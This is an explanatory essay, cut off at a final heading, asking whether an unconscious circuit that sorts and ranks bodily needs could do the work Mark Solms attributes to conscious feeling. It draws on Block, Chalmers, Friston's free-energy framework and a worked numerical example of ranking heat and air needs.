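# Could an unconscious categorising circuit do the work attributed to conscious feeling?

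## What the question asks

Hunger, thirst, fear and breathlessness are feelings, states that there is something it is like to be in. A number of neuroscientists think that animals have feelings because feelings indicate which of the body's needs is at stake, how pressing it is, and whether the animal's current behaviour is helping. The obvious objection is that a mechanism could sort needs, rank them and respond to them without feeling anything. Whether this is so is partly a question for neuroscience and partly one for the philosophy of mind, and the answer depends a good deal on which mechanism is meant and what "could" means.

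In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2021) uses the example of escaping from a burning building. Suppose a woman is in an unfamiliar building filling with smoke. She cannot see an exit and has no plan. As carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, she begins to feel starved of air. She tries a corridor and the feeling gets worse, so she turns back. On the stairs it eases slightly, so she keeps going down.

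According to the clinical review *Acute dyspnea in the emergency department*, a rise of about 4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) in arterial carbon dioxide pressure is enough to make a healthy person short of breath. Oxygen has to fall much further, to below about 60 mmHg, before lack of oxygen alone has the same effect.

Suppose a small wheeled machine starts beside her. It has a carbon dioxide sensor and a memory that holds the previous reading. Its only rule is to keep going if the new reading is lower than the previous one and turn if it is higher. It leaves the corridor where she does and takes the same stairs. Hardly anyone would say that the machine feels short of breath. If it gets out by the same route, we can ask what her feeling contributed.

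### The terms

To categorise is to sort inputs into distinct kinds so that each kind can get its own response. A coin-sorting machine categorises coins. A *categorising circuit* is any mechanism, made of nerve cells or something else, that sorts inputs or needs into kinds and passes the result on to guide action. The definition doesn't specify whether the circuit feels anything. The needs that matter most here are *homeostatic needs*, which arise when a vital quantity leaves the range in which the organism survives. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives a settling point of 36.5 to 37.5 °C for human core body temperature.

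*Affect* covers all the states that evaluate how things are going for the organism. Researchers dispute whether every such state is felt, and usage varies even within one author's work. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) treats "affect" as the technical term for feeling. By 2026, Solms and colleagues allow that some affective functions need not involve consciousness, and they make their strong claim only about feeling. "Affect" and "feeling" should therefore be kept distinct, or any evaluating state found in a brain or a machine will seem to be a feeling.

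*Valence* is the goodness or badness of a state for the system that is in it. Suffocation has negative valence, and the first clean breath has positive valence. It is less clear whether a falling reading is good for the machine itself or only from its builder's standpoint.

The *functional role* of a state is what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Air hunger typically follows a rise in carbon dioxide. It leads to gasping, a change of direction and complaints about the air, and it interacts with fear and beliefs about where the exits are. Functionalists hold that a role of this kind is all there is to being a given mental state. *A Role for Qualia* (Rapaport, 2022) summarises the doctrine as the view that a state's identity depends on its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, and not on its internal constitution.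 One can accept that air hunger has a functional role and still think there is more to air hunger than that role.

### Experience and access

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes two kinds of consciousness that people often confuse. *Phenomenal consciousness* is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block does not think anyone can define it without circularity, and he points to it with synonyms and examples such as seeing, hearing and having a pain. A state has *access consciousness* if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. Block treats these three conditions as jointly sufficient but does not require the one about speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

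Block starts from blindsight to show that a person could, in principle, have access to information without any experience of it. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly about stimuli there when an experimenter gives them a few options. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who needs no prompting. This person just knows that there is an X on the left, without any visual experience of it. Block knows of no actual case, but the description seems to make sense. One can invent a similar case for breathing, in which someone feels no air hunger or other discomfort but just knows, from moment to moment, whether her carbon dioxide has gone up or down, and reasons and acts on that knowledge.

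The wheeled machine has less than this. Its sensor reading controls its wheels, but the machine doesn't reason, so it can't use the reading as a premise. This leaves at least three conditions to distinguish: a signal that only steers behaviour, a signal that is available for reasoning and deliberate action, and an experience.

Block's distinction between experience and access exposes a tempting mistake, which is to credit experience with a function that has only been shown for access. Suppose a patient feels no air hunger and also fails to leave a smoke-filled room. If the patient lacks both the experience and the access, the missing access could explain the failure by itself, so the case doesn't show that the feeling is what gets people out of rooms. Block does not say that experience is useless, and he grants that missing experience might be the reason access is missing.

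### Easy and hard problems

In the same year the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, drew a related distinction between two sorts of explanation. The "easy" problems ask how a system performs some function, where "function" means any causal role in producing behaviour. His list begins with the ability to discriminate, categorise and react to stimuli. It also includes the integration of information, the reporting of mental states, a system's access to its own internal states, attention, the deliberate control of behaviour, and the difference between waking and sleep. Chalmers expects the details to take a century or two to work out, but the form of the answer is clear, because explaining a function only requires specifying a mechanism that performs it.

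The "hard" problem is why performing these functions comes with experience. Chalmers supports the division by comparing consciousness with the gene. If someone understands how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, they have misunderstood the word "gene". He argues that people make no such mistake when they understand how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information and still ask why any of it is experienced.

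For the woman on the stairs, the easy problem is how her nervous system detects carbon dioxide, distinguishes this need from others and changes her direction. The hard problem is why this feels awful to her. Categorisation is part of the easy problem, so a full account of her categorising circuit would leave the hard problem open if Chalmers is right. He says experience may turn out to play an important cognitive role, but denies that we can know in advance that explaining a given cognitive function will also explain experience. Solms replies that Chalmers was looking at the wrong functions, such as vision, and that the function of feeling is different.

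Not everyone accepts the division between easy and hard problems. Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, calls it "a major misdirector of attention". He compares Chalmers to an imaginary vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, development and growth are the easy problems, and that life itself is the hard one. Chalmers had already denied the parallel in his original paper, arguing that what needed explaining about life was always a set of functions. The philosopher Baetu examines three ways of marking off the hard problem: whether the phenomenon has a functional definition, whether it seems merely to accompany some other process, and whether the data are first-person. He argues that none of them separates consciousness from phenomena that scientists can explain mechanistically. If Dennett or Baetu is right, a good enough account of the circuit might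 leave nothing more to explain. The division is still useful for stating the dispute, as long as nobody assumes that it settles it.

### Which circuit?

"An unconscious circuit" could refer to at least three very different things.

The most demanding case is an exact physical duplicate of the woman that has no experience. Philosophers call such an imagined creature a zombie, which *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* defines as physically identical to a conscious being but not conscious at all. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* uses the word more loosely, requiring only that a zombie match a conscious subject in the relevant physical, functional or behavioural respects.

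A *functional equivalent* has the same internal causal organisation as the woman but may consist of different material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a functional organisation by its components, the possible states of each component, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the rules that fix the outputs. Nothing else about the components matters, so a silicon system could in principle have the same organisation as a brain, with one chip for each neuron.

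Described coarsely enough, a brain is a system of two parts, the left and right hemispheres, as are a great many other things. Chalmers therefore requires a description detailed enough to determine all of the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, and he suggests that the level of neurons will do.

A *substitute* only does the same job, and may do it by quite different means. The wheeled machine is a very partial substitute. Air hunger also disturbs the woman's concentration, affects her memory of the building and makes her call for help, and nothing in the machine corresponds to these effects.

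Equivalents and substitutes are easy to confuse because some authors call any two systems with the same inputs and outputs "functionally equivalent". Flanagan and Polger (1995) do so in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* when they discuss the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. Two such systems can still work differently inside. In this report, they are substitutes for one another, and whether they are also equivalents depends on their internal workings.

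### Which "could"?

Flanagan and Polger also warn that "could" has several senses. It may mean that something is conceivable without contradiction, that the laws of nature allow it, or that some brain or machine actually does it. Likelihood is a separate question. Their example is a picnic on the moon attended by the Pope and Mother Teresa, which in 1995 was logically and physically possible but was not going to happen.

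These senses differ in strength. Whatever actually happens is possible under the laws of nature, and whatever those laws permit involves no contradiction. But something can involve no contradiction and still break the laws of nature, and something those laws permit may never happen. Showing that one kind of circuit could do the work also does not show that another kind could.

Any competent hobbyist could build the wheeled machine, so the answer is yes in all three senses for a substitute that follows a carbon dioxide gradient. But the machine is not functionally equivalent to the woman, so this answer is no evidence about whether a functional equivalent of her would lack air hunger.

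Many people find they can conceive of a particle-for-particle duplicate who picks the same stairs but feels nothing. It does not follow that the laws of nature allow such a duplicate. Chalmers points out that many people who think an unconscious replica is logically possible do not wish to deny that any actual replica would be conscious. He adds that a world without relativity is also intelligible, but that this does not refute Einstein.

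The main disagreement about functional equivalents is whether the laws of nature allow them to lack experience. Flanagan and Polger hold that, as far as anyone knows, the laws allow creatures that are functionally indistinguishable from humans but have no experience. Chalmers argues that a fine-grained functional equivalent of a conscious being would in fact have the same experiences, and Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a way to reject that argument. Nobody has built such an equivalent of a human brain, so there is no actual case to examine.

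Feeling could still do work in humans even if engineers built a substitute that did everything feeling is supposed to do. Block compares this to a hydraulic computer, which calculates by moving water. An electrical computer might have the same organisation without using water, but the water still does the work in the hydraulic one. Solms similarly points out that humans walk on legs even though many species get about without them.

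Given these distinctions, two of Solms's claims are compatible. In 2019 he granted that non-conscious "feelings" could conceivably have done the job, had evolution found another way. In 2026 he and his colleagues doubt that the function of feeling can go on without any experience. The earlier remark allows for a substitute, while the later one concerns any system with the particular organisation they describe, and so covers functional equivalents at whatever level of detail that description requires. Building a substitute without that organisation would not refute the later claim, and Solms cannot defend it merely by pointing out that people feel.

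### Five jobs

The work that Solms and his colleagues attribute to feeling divides into five jobs, and an unconscious circuit might do some of them but not others.

1. Registering a need. The woman's air hunger tells her that something is wrong with her breathing, and how badly, before it is too late to act.
2. Telling needs apart. Overheating and suffocation are both dangerous in a fire, but they call for different actions, and someone who only keeps away from the flames may still suffocate.
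3. Ranking needs. She cannot attend to everything at once. Solms and colleagues give the homelier example of a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute.
4. Guiding choice in new situations. No reflex contains the floor plan of this building, so she has to try a direction and find out from the change in her breathing whether it was a good one.
5. Learning from the result. If the stairs brought relief, she is more likely to try stairs next time.

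The wheeled machine registers one quantity and uses it to steer through a building it has never been in, so it does the first and fourth jobs in a crude way. It has at most one need to track, so it doesn't have to tell needs apart or rank them. It also learns nothing, since it will follow the same rule in the next fire.

Solms does not think that registering and correcting a deviation requires feeling. He does not believe that thermostats are conscious, and he notes that the human body regulates its blood pressure without feeling. He claims that feeling is required when an organism with several needs must act in situations its built-in responses don't cover. Flanagan and Polger doubt that even this requires experience. They ask why evolution could not have wired sensors for heat and impending blood loss directly to the right actions. They answer the objection that an animal's flexibility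 requires feeling by saying that computers learn without awareness, and that people often do too. They suspect, though, that consciousness does in fact help humans learn.

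## The theory that feelings sort and rank needs

Solms developed his theory with Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for a mathematical account of how living things maintain themselves. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) proposed that affect arises when a self-maintaining system measures how far it is from the states it needs to be in, provided we consider the measurement from the system's own point of view. By 2026 Solms and a larger group were arguing that anyone who understood the mechanism of feeling would see that it has to involve experience. Most of the mechanism is easy to follow, but difficulties arise at the few points where Solms moves from what the mechanism does to what it feels like.

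### From a need to an action

The account starts with a homeostatic need and the body's built-in response to it. A mammal that gets too hot sweats or pants, which usually cools it down. Solms thinks of such reflexes as predictions that natural selection has built into the body. He extends the idea to emotional needs: fleeing corrects a danger signal (fear), attacking corrects a frustration signal (rage), and crying and searching correct a separation signal (panic). As long as the built-in response works, none of this requires consciousness.

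Built-in responses stop working when conditions differ too much from those in which they evolved. Solms and colleagues describe a population of animals trapped in a burning building with only their reflexes. The animals behave more randomly, a few happen to do the right thing, and the survivors pass on whatever genes inclined them to do it. The species may end up with a new instinct, but that doesn't help the animals that died. Solms and colleagues say an animal with feelings could change course during the fire, because it would register a growing deviation as bad and a shrinking one as good.

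A number would be enough to represent a single need. Solms accepts that an error signal of 8/10 is simply greater than one of 5/10, and that a domestic heating system can regulate such a quantity. The problem arises when an organism has several needs. Suppose an animal in a fire scores 8/10 for overheating and 8/10 for suffocation. If the two were interchangeable, it could add them to get a "total need" of 16/20. It could then halve the total to 8/20 by escaping the flames, but it would still suffocate.

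Solms also imagines an animal with 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness. Sleeping would reduce the total most, but it is a poor choice if a predator is nearby. A fixed exchange rate between the two won't work either, because fear should outrank sleepiness in some situations and not in others.

The organism therefore has to code each need as its own category, which Solms compares to giving each a colour or a flavour. He doesn't deny that it must eventually compare its options on one scale, since it can't turn left and right at once. Solms and colleagues explain in a footnote that their framework uses a single quantity to choose between courses of action, but computes it from a model that keeps the needs separate and ensures the organism meets each of them.

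The ranking happens mainly in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain where, according to Solms, the error signals for all needs converge. Next to it lie the superior colliculi, which hold a rough map of what matters in the surroundings. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker calls the mechanism the "midbrain selection triangle". It ranks needs against one another and against current opportunities, so a moderate thirst might rank first if there is water within reach. The organism feels the top-ranked need and deals with the others automatically. Solms notes, for example, that someone fleeing danger may wet themselves without thinking about it.

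The organism then acts voluntarily to meet the winning need, adjusting its confidence in what it is doing as it acts. It leaves its confidence levels for other needs fixed. Actions that reliably bring relief become habits, and the feelings that accompanied them fade. A learner driver may feel anxious about every gear change, for example, but a year later can change gear while thinking about something else. Solms thinks organisms would run entirely on automatic responses if they could, and that they have feelings because they keep encountering things they didn't expect.

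The midbrain can choose which need to prioritise only by comparing needs that the nervous system has already registered and kept apart, and at that stage most of them are unfelt. The lecturer's need to urinate is part of this comparison throughout the lecture, but another need takes priority. So on Solms's own account, needs can be sorted and ranked without being felt, at least for every need except the one prioritised.

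Solms is not entirely consistent about whether feeling ranks needs. In 2019 he wrote that feeling enables organisms to prioritise their needs, which suggests that feeling does the ranking. In his 2021 account, the midbrain ranks the needs and feeling is the result. The later version seems better, since a feeling can hardly determine whether it will occur. But it gives feeling a smaller role, because registering needs, telling them apart and ranking them all start before the feeling does. What remains is mostly guiding choice in new situations and learning from the result.

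### Free energy, precision and the boundary

Solms uses Friston's mathematics to turn this sketch into a mechanism. Its central quantity is *free energy*, which measures, roughly, how badly a system's predictions fit the signals it receives. Living things "predict", in a technical sense that involves no thinking, that they will be in states in which they can survive. A body temperature of 37 °C fits the human prediction and one of 41 °C does not, so a system that keeps its free energy low will also tend to stay alive. Solms gives a simplified formula in his 2019 paper. For a single signal it comes to

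F = ½(ωe² − log ω)

Here F is free energy and e is the prediction error, the difference between the signal and the prediction. ω is *precision*, the reliability the system assigns to the signal, which determines how much weight it gives the error. An animal benefits from giving sight more precision relative to hearing by day than at night.

Suppose the error is 2 and the precision is 1, so that free energy is 2. The system can lower free energy by acting to change the signal, revising its prediction, or adjusting the precision. In Solms's equations, precision moves towards 1/e², where e is the error. With an error of 2, precision falls to 0.25 and free energy to about 1.2. With an error of 0.5, precision would rise to 4. Roughly speaking, the system's confidence falls when its predictions keep failing and rises when they come true.

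Solms equates action with changing the signal, perception with revising the prediction, and affect with adjusting the precision. He attributes this adjustment to the reticular activating system, a brainstem network that controls arousal and alters how strongly neurons in the cortex respond.

Taken literally, the rule for precision implies that a suffocating animal should gradually come to treat its own alarm as noise, because large errors reduce the weight of a signal. Solms seems to answer that an animal cannot revise its most basic expectations about oxygen or temperature, because these come from its species and not from experience, and that errors in them therefore take priority over errors about the outside world. He also offers the equations only as a broad outline.

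A more basic worry is that adjusting precision sounds like a description of attention. Anil Seth (2021), a neuroscientist, raises it in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, a review of Solms's book *The Hidden Spring*. Seth agrees with Solms that feelings and the regulation of the body are central to consciousness. But he points out that researchers typically associate optimising precision with attention, which is not the same thing as consciousness.

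Solms treats attention as the effect of precision on perception, while affect concerns the organism's own needs. This distinguishes two uses of precision, but it doesn't explain why either should feel like anything. Satellite navigation software can assign lower confidence to the satellite signal among tall buildings and rely more on the car's own sensors, but hardly anyone thinks it feels uncertain.

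*Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a talk in which Solms in turn rejects Seth's view that affect is perception of the body's interior. He argues that people can notice their heartbeat or a gurgling stomach with complete indifference, that pain and fright often come from outside, and that missing one's brother is not obviously about the viscera. He adds that most monitoring of the body's interior is unconscious, so it is an odd place to look for the essential mechanism of consciousness. But most homeostasis is also unconscious, so the same argument counts against explaining consciousness by simple homeostasis, and Solms has to rely on the features that his "extended" form adds.

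Friston's account also includes the *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary between a system's internal states and everything outside it. The outside affects the system only through the blanket's sensory states, and the system affects the outside only through the blanket's active states. For a nervous system, the outside includes the rest of the body. The brain therefore has to infer the level of carbon dioxide in the blood from the signals that reach it, and it can be wrong.

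Solms and colleagues argue that an agent with perfect access to its own condition would have no place for subjectivity, because it would have nothing to be uncertain about. They think such access is physically impossible for a brain of about 1.5 kilograms, which must infer the state of some 30 trillion cells through about 10 million sensory neurons.

Solms concludes from these ideas that all consciousness is "felt uncertainty". The organism has to keep its free energy low, it can only estimate how it is doing because of the blanket, and precision reflects how far it trusts that estimate and its current plan. The word "uncertainty" may mislead, because the confidence that matters in the theory is confidence in survival. A diver who is certain that her tank is empty feels bad because she has lost confidence that she will survive. The mathematics gives a reasonable account of this uncertainty,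 but a separate argument is needed to show that it is felt.

### From different in kind to different in feel

Solms and colleagues base that argument on three features of affect: its valence, its division into categories, and the priority of one need over the rest. The categories matter most for this question, and Solms made them pivotal in 2019. He wrote that nothing about minimising free energy distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes, since the values involved could remain purely quantitative. He argued that this changes when a complex organism has to keep different kinds of quantities apart and its priorities shift with the situation.

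Solms and colleagues argue roughly that needs are categorical variables, which differ from one another in quality, whereas the values of a single continuous variable differ only in quantity. On this view, thirst and sleepiness feel different because they differ in quality. They cautiously say that the categorical nature of needs "might well be the evolutionary basis of qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), but a little further on they treat qualitative difference as part of what a feeling is.

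This argument relies on two meanings of "quality". Variables differ in quality, in the statistical sense, if they are of different kinds, whereas experiences differ in quality if they feel different. Solms and colleagues rightly say, as an illustration, that the difference between 70 kg and 90 kg is quantitative, while the difference between weight and height is qualitative. But a clinic's spreadsheet can keep weight and height in separate columns and calculate body mass index from them without mixing them up, and it would be odd to conclude that height feels different from weight to the spreadsheet.

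The example of overheating and suffocation shows that an organism cannot manage its needs with one undifferentiated total. It needs at least two quantities, each with its own limits, and some way of keeping track of which is which. Labels or separate wires would be enough for that. Animals may use felt qualities to keep track, but the example doesn't show that they have to.

Solms's own example of a lecturer with a full bladder also implies that categorical coding is not sufficient for feeling. The need is as distinct from hunger or fear in the middle of the lecture as at the end. If belonging to a distinct category were enough to make a need felt, the lecturer would feel it throughout, but Solms says that the lecturer doesn't.

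Solms could reply that his theory requires more than categories. The spreadsheet has no needs, ranks nothing and cannot die, and the theory requires all of these conditions together. This is a fair reply, but it means that the other conditions, or the combination, must explain why there is feeling. Categories may still help explain why feelings differ from one another, since an organism that feels its needs would benefit from being able to tell the feelings apart. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that there are feelings.

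### Bad for the organism, seen from its own side

Solms and colleagues begin with valence. A shortage of oxygen is bad for the animal in the fire but not for the universe, so they infer that valence is subjective, in what they call a limited sense of the word.

The fact that a state is bad for an organism doesn't show that the organism experiences it as bad. High blood pressure is bad for the people who have it, but most of them feel nothing. Drought is bad for an oak tree, and Solms doesn't claim that every living thing is conscious.

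The Markov blanket is meant to give the system a point of view. Solms (2021) argues that only the system itself has access to its internal states as internal states, but adds that this does not make every self-organising system sentient. Solms and Friston also allow that one can attribute a subjective perspective to a computer or even to a zombie. An unmanned submarine steers by its instruments and has to infer where the seabed is, sometimes wrongly. It has its own side of a boundary in the relevant sense, but that gives us little reason to think it has experiences.

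The remaining task is to prioritise needs. Solms has good reason to connect this with consciousness, because people become aware of their breathing when something goes wrong with it. But this may show only a connection with what Block calls access consciousness, since the need given priority is the one that becomes available for deliberate action.

None of this refutes the theory, because a combination can have properties that its parts lack. Solms and colleagues say they are using their terms in a "deflationary" sense, and that a feeling simply is a valenced, qualitatively distinct, subjective state that has priority over others. Solms compares mind and brain to thunder and lightning to support the idea that one process can have two aspects. He says both are manifestations of an electrical discharge, so lightning doesn't produce thunder.

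Perhaps feeling and brainstem arousal are related in the same way. But people had to investigate storms to learn about electrical discharge; they couldn't have worked it out from the meaning of "thunder". If feeling and the mechanism are one process, we would have to discover that by investigation too. Solms and colleagues make the stronger claim that we know in advance that explaining the function of feeling will "automatically explain experience".

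Solms and colleagues support the stronger claim with a variation on the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour. In their version, Mary studies affect instead. She would then know that a system of the kind they describe must infer its states subjectively, qualitatively and selectively. They say it follows that there must be something it is like to be the system. Mary would certainly know how the system works, but their opponents dispute that the conclusion follows, so the story doesn't advance the argument much.

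A referee of the 2018 paper raised the related objection that a functional theory cannot solve the hard problem, because the hard problem is mainly a challenge to functional theories. Solms and Friston replied that experience is less extrinsic to the function of feeling than to the function of vision. This may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than that experience is inseparable from the function of feeling.

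The comparison that Solms and colleagues make with vision has some force. If one person's experience of red were exchanged for another person's experience of green, arguably neither would behave differently. Solms and colleagues think that exchanging pleasure for pain, however, would surely lead to fatal choices, which suggests that feelings are more closely connected with behaviour than colours are. But they concede in a footnote that the argument shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it can feel like.

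### Is an unfelt feeling a contradiction?

Solms often gives a shorter argument, based on the meaning of "feeling". In 2019 he asked who had ever heard of an unconscious feeling, and in a seminar abstract he describes affective feeling as "conscious by definition". Yet in 2021 he insisted that this was not a semantic point. In the 2022 talk he says that a feeling nobody felt would not be a feeling, and soon afterwards that his position rests on evidence and not on the meanings of words.

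Every feeling is felt by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether a particular brain mechanism produces feelings. Similarly, we can know that every widow has been married without knowing whether a particular woman is a widow. Solms called it perverse to ask why affective arousal does not go on without any inner feel, and he explained "affective arousal" as the arousal of feeling. Defined that way, affective arousal cannot occur without feeling. But someone who asks whether the mechanism could run unfelt is asking whether its activity counts as the arousal of feeling at all.

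Solms's evidence is mainly about the brainstem. Damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of it can cause a coma. Electrical stimulation of the substantia nigra, a region in the upper brainstem, brought on sudden suicidal depression in one patient. Brain scans show that the upper brainstem is highly active when people feel intense fear, sadness, anger or joy. The standard drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis act on chemicals that originate there. Solms also cites children born without a cortex who show emotional responses.

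He says that on the conventional view, the brainstem is like a television's power supply and the cortex provides the picture. He thinks the evidence shows that the brainstem also contributes feelings of its own. Seth disagrees, citing many studies in which activity in cortical networks is the best guide to recovery from coma and the vegetative state.

Even if Solms is right about where feelings come from, this evidence does little to show whether the same mechanism could work without them. A coma removes feeling and deliberate behaviour together. The patient with the electrode reported a feeling, which suggests that stimulating the region can produce one. To show that the mechanism needs feelings, Solms would need evidence that the relevant kind of ranking and flexible choice never continues once feeling has gone.

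Some philosophers accept unconscious states of the kind that Solms rules out, although they would describe them differently. David Rosenthal argues that pains can exist when nobody is aware of them. People say they had a headache all afternoon, even though they were absorbed in something for part of that time and didn't notice it. Rosenthal takes this literally, and holds that the headache continued but for a while there was nothing it was like to have it.

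Rosenthal also holds that a mental quality is defined by its place among the other qualities a creature can tell apart. Since creatures can tell things apart unconsciously, he thinks mental qualities can occur unconsciously too. If he is right, a difference in mental quality need not be felt, and the argument from categories to feelings fails at that step.

Solms would deny that an unnoticed headache is a feeling, and he would be correct in the terminology used here. He says in the talk that he doesn't mind if others apply the words "affect" and "emotion" to unconscious processes. In saying so, he concedes that the word "feeling" cannot settle whether a state that performs the function of a headache has to be felt. He and Rosenthal could agree on how to use the word and still disagree about that.

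Thomas Nagel, the philosopher whose definition of consciousness Solms uses, is sympathetic to the theory. Solms and colleagues quote a 2023 lecture in which Nagel describes as persuasive the case that affect is the core of conscious experience. He takes it to mean that affect, with its positive or negative valence, is sufficient for consciousness. They also report that Nagel accepts, in his 2021 comment on *The Hidden Spring*, that an "affective zombie" is logically impossible.

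How much Nagel concedes here depends on what "affective" means. Solms and colleagues note that in the lecture Nagel uses "affect" where they would say "feeling". If "affective" just means "felt", he concedes little, since everyone agrees that a creature can't have feelings without feeling them. If he means that nothing could have the mechanism without the feeling, he concedes far more.

*The User-Illusion of Consciousness*, Dennett's comment on the book, is friendly for a very different reason. The blog post *Information Processing Illusion?* quotes a passage in which Dennett says that some people hope the brain will escape functional explanation. He says that he and Solms want to rule this out by showing how the brain "harnesses affect to get the many jobs done". A reader's comment under the post quotes another passage, in which Dennett explains the "phenomenality" of such states by what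 they motivate us to do. The same reader interprets Dennett as doubting that affect is always conscious.

If what a state motivates us to do explains why it feels like something, then explaining everything a need makes the organism do leaves no gap between coding the need and feeling it. Solms can use this to defend the step from categories to feelings, but only if he uses "feeling" in Dennett's sense. The burning building example is persuasive largely because readers understand the word in its ordinary sense, in which suffocating feels awful.

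## A circuit that sorts and ranks needs, worked through

We can see how much of the burning-building example depends on feeling by replacing the animal with arithmetic and checking which of the five jobs still get done. The example below is invented, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

### Two needs and two actions

An agent has two needs, heat and air, each scored from 0 (ideal) to 10 (death). It starts at (8, 8), with heat listed first. It has two possible actions. Action A, standing under a sprinkler in a sealed room, changes heat by −6 and air by +2. Action B, leaning out of a window above the flames, changes heat by +1 and air by −3. Neither score can fall below 0. For now, the circuit that controls the agent already has the effects of both actions in its memory.

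Suppose the circuit adds the two needs and takes the action that gives the lower total. A leads to (2, 10), a total of 12, and B leads to (9, 5), a total of 14, so the circuit picks A and the agent suffocates.

Giving air more weight doesn't help. If each point of air counts as *w* points of heat, A changes the total by −6 + 2*w* and B changes it by 1 − 3*w*, whatever the current needs are, so the circuit picks the same action at every step. If *w* is below 1.4, it picks A and the agent suffocates. If *w* is above 1.4, it picks B, reaches (9, 5), picks B again and dies of overheating at (10, 2). Solms and colleagues are right that a simple weighted sum isn't enough, at least for an agent with these options.

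Now suppose the circuit keeps the two numbers separate and chooses the action that leaves the worse need as low as possible. From (8, 8), A would leave the worse need at 10 and B would leave it at 9, so the circuit picks B, which takes the agent to (9, 5). Heat is now more urgent. A would lead to (3, 7) and B to (10, 2), so the circuit picks A. From there, A would push air up to 9 and B would lead to (4, 4), so it picks B, and the agent is out of immediate danger.

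It would be a mistake to conclude that a single number can never do the job. The circuit can also square or cube each need before adding them:

| What the circuit minimises | After A: (2, 10) | After B: (9, 5) | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the needs | 12 | 14 | A, fatal |
| Sum of their squares | 104 | 106 | A, fatal |
| Sum of their cubes | 1008 | 854 | B |
| The worse need | 10 | 9 | B |

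The sum of squares narrowly fails, but the sum of cubes succeeds, and its next two choices match those of the circuit that tracks the worse need. Cubing works because it gives a need much more weight as it approaches the limit. A rise from 1 to 2 adds 7 to the total, while a rise from 9 to 10 adds 271.

Even cubing isn't always safe. If the agent had to choose between (0, 10) and (9, 9), the sums of the cubes would be 1000 and 1458, so the circuit would choose (0, 10) and the agent would die. A rule that treats 10 as a strict limit would avoid this.

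So the job requires separate channels for the needs and a suitable rule for combining them. The rule may produce a single number, as long as the circuit computes it from separately tracked needs. Solms and colleagues' own framework also chooses between actions this way. The calculation contains no term for feeling. For the circuit, "heat" and "air" differ in kind only in that they come from different sensors, occupy different places in its memory and respond differently to the two actions.

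These differences are enough to make it fatal to mistake one need for the other. Suppose someone swaps the two sensor wires. At (8, 8) the circuit still picks B, because the swap doesn't change the readings. At (9, 5) it now reads (5, 9), calculates that B will lead to (6, 6), and picks B again. The agent dies of overheating. So even if exchanging pleasure for pain would be fatal, as Solms and colleagues argue, that alone can't show that the exchanged states are felt.

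Nerve cells could rank needs without anything that looks like a calculation. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* describes drive as the outcome of a competition in which each need has its own population of neurons. The activity of each population rises with the error in its need, sustains itself and suppresses the other populations. A severe need would tend to win and then control behaviour.

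### Acting on uncertain information

The circuit has so far known exactly what each action will do. The woman in the fire doesn't know where the air is, so suppose that the agent must go either left or right to find a window. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that air is to the left. "Belief" here means only a stored probability. A draught then comes from the left, and draughts of this sort point the right way 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

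(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If a second draught also comes from the left, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second draught comes from the right, the probability goes back to 0.5.

The circuit can use the same numbers to decide whether to wait for more evidence. Once it has a belief of 0.8, waiting for exactly one more draught is pointless. If that draught also favours left, the agent goes left as it would have anyway, and if it favours right, both directions are equally likely and the agent can only guess. Waiting for two more could be worthwhile, because the agent can change direction if both contradict the first, and the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Whether the agent can wait that long depends on how badly it needs air. This uncertainty affects what the agent does, as uncertainty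 does in Solms's theory, but nothing so far requires it to be felt.

Real organisms are also uncertain about their own needs. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, including Solms, used Friston's mathematics to simulate an agent with this problem in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026). The agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid and must manage hunger, thirst and oxygen, any of which can kill it. It receives a separate noisy signal about each need. Drinking relieves thirst, but the water covers the agent and its oxygen falls, so drinking at the wrong moment is dangerous in much the same way as action A.

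The researchers compared two ways of giving an urgent need priority. The first made the signal about the worst need more reliable and the other signals less reliable. The second made food or water more attractive as the agent became hungrier or thirstier. The agent survived for an average of 56% of a 120-step episode with neither method, 83% with the first alone, 67% with the second alone, and 94% with both. The second method alone was not clearly better than neither in this test, but it did help on average across 72 further layouts.

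More reliable signals helped partly by providing more information, because in this simulation the body really did send a clearer signal about the worst need. Adjusting preferences kept the most endangered need further from its lethal limit, which the better signals did not clearly do. So giving a need priority can mean knowing more about it or acting on it sooner, and the word "urgency" covers both. Grimbly and colleagues note that we cannot tell from an animal's behaviour alone which mechanism it uses.

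### Learning from relief

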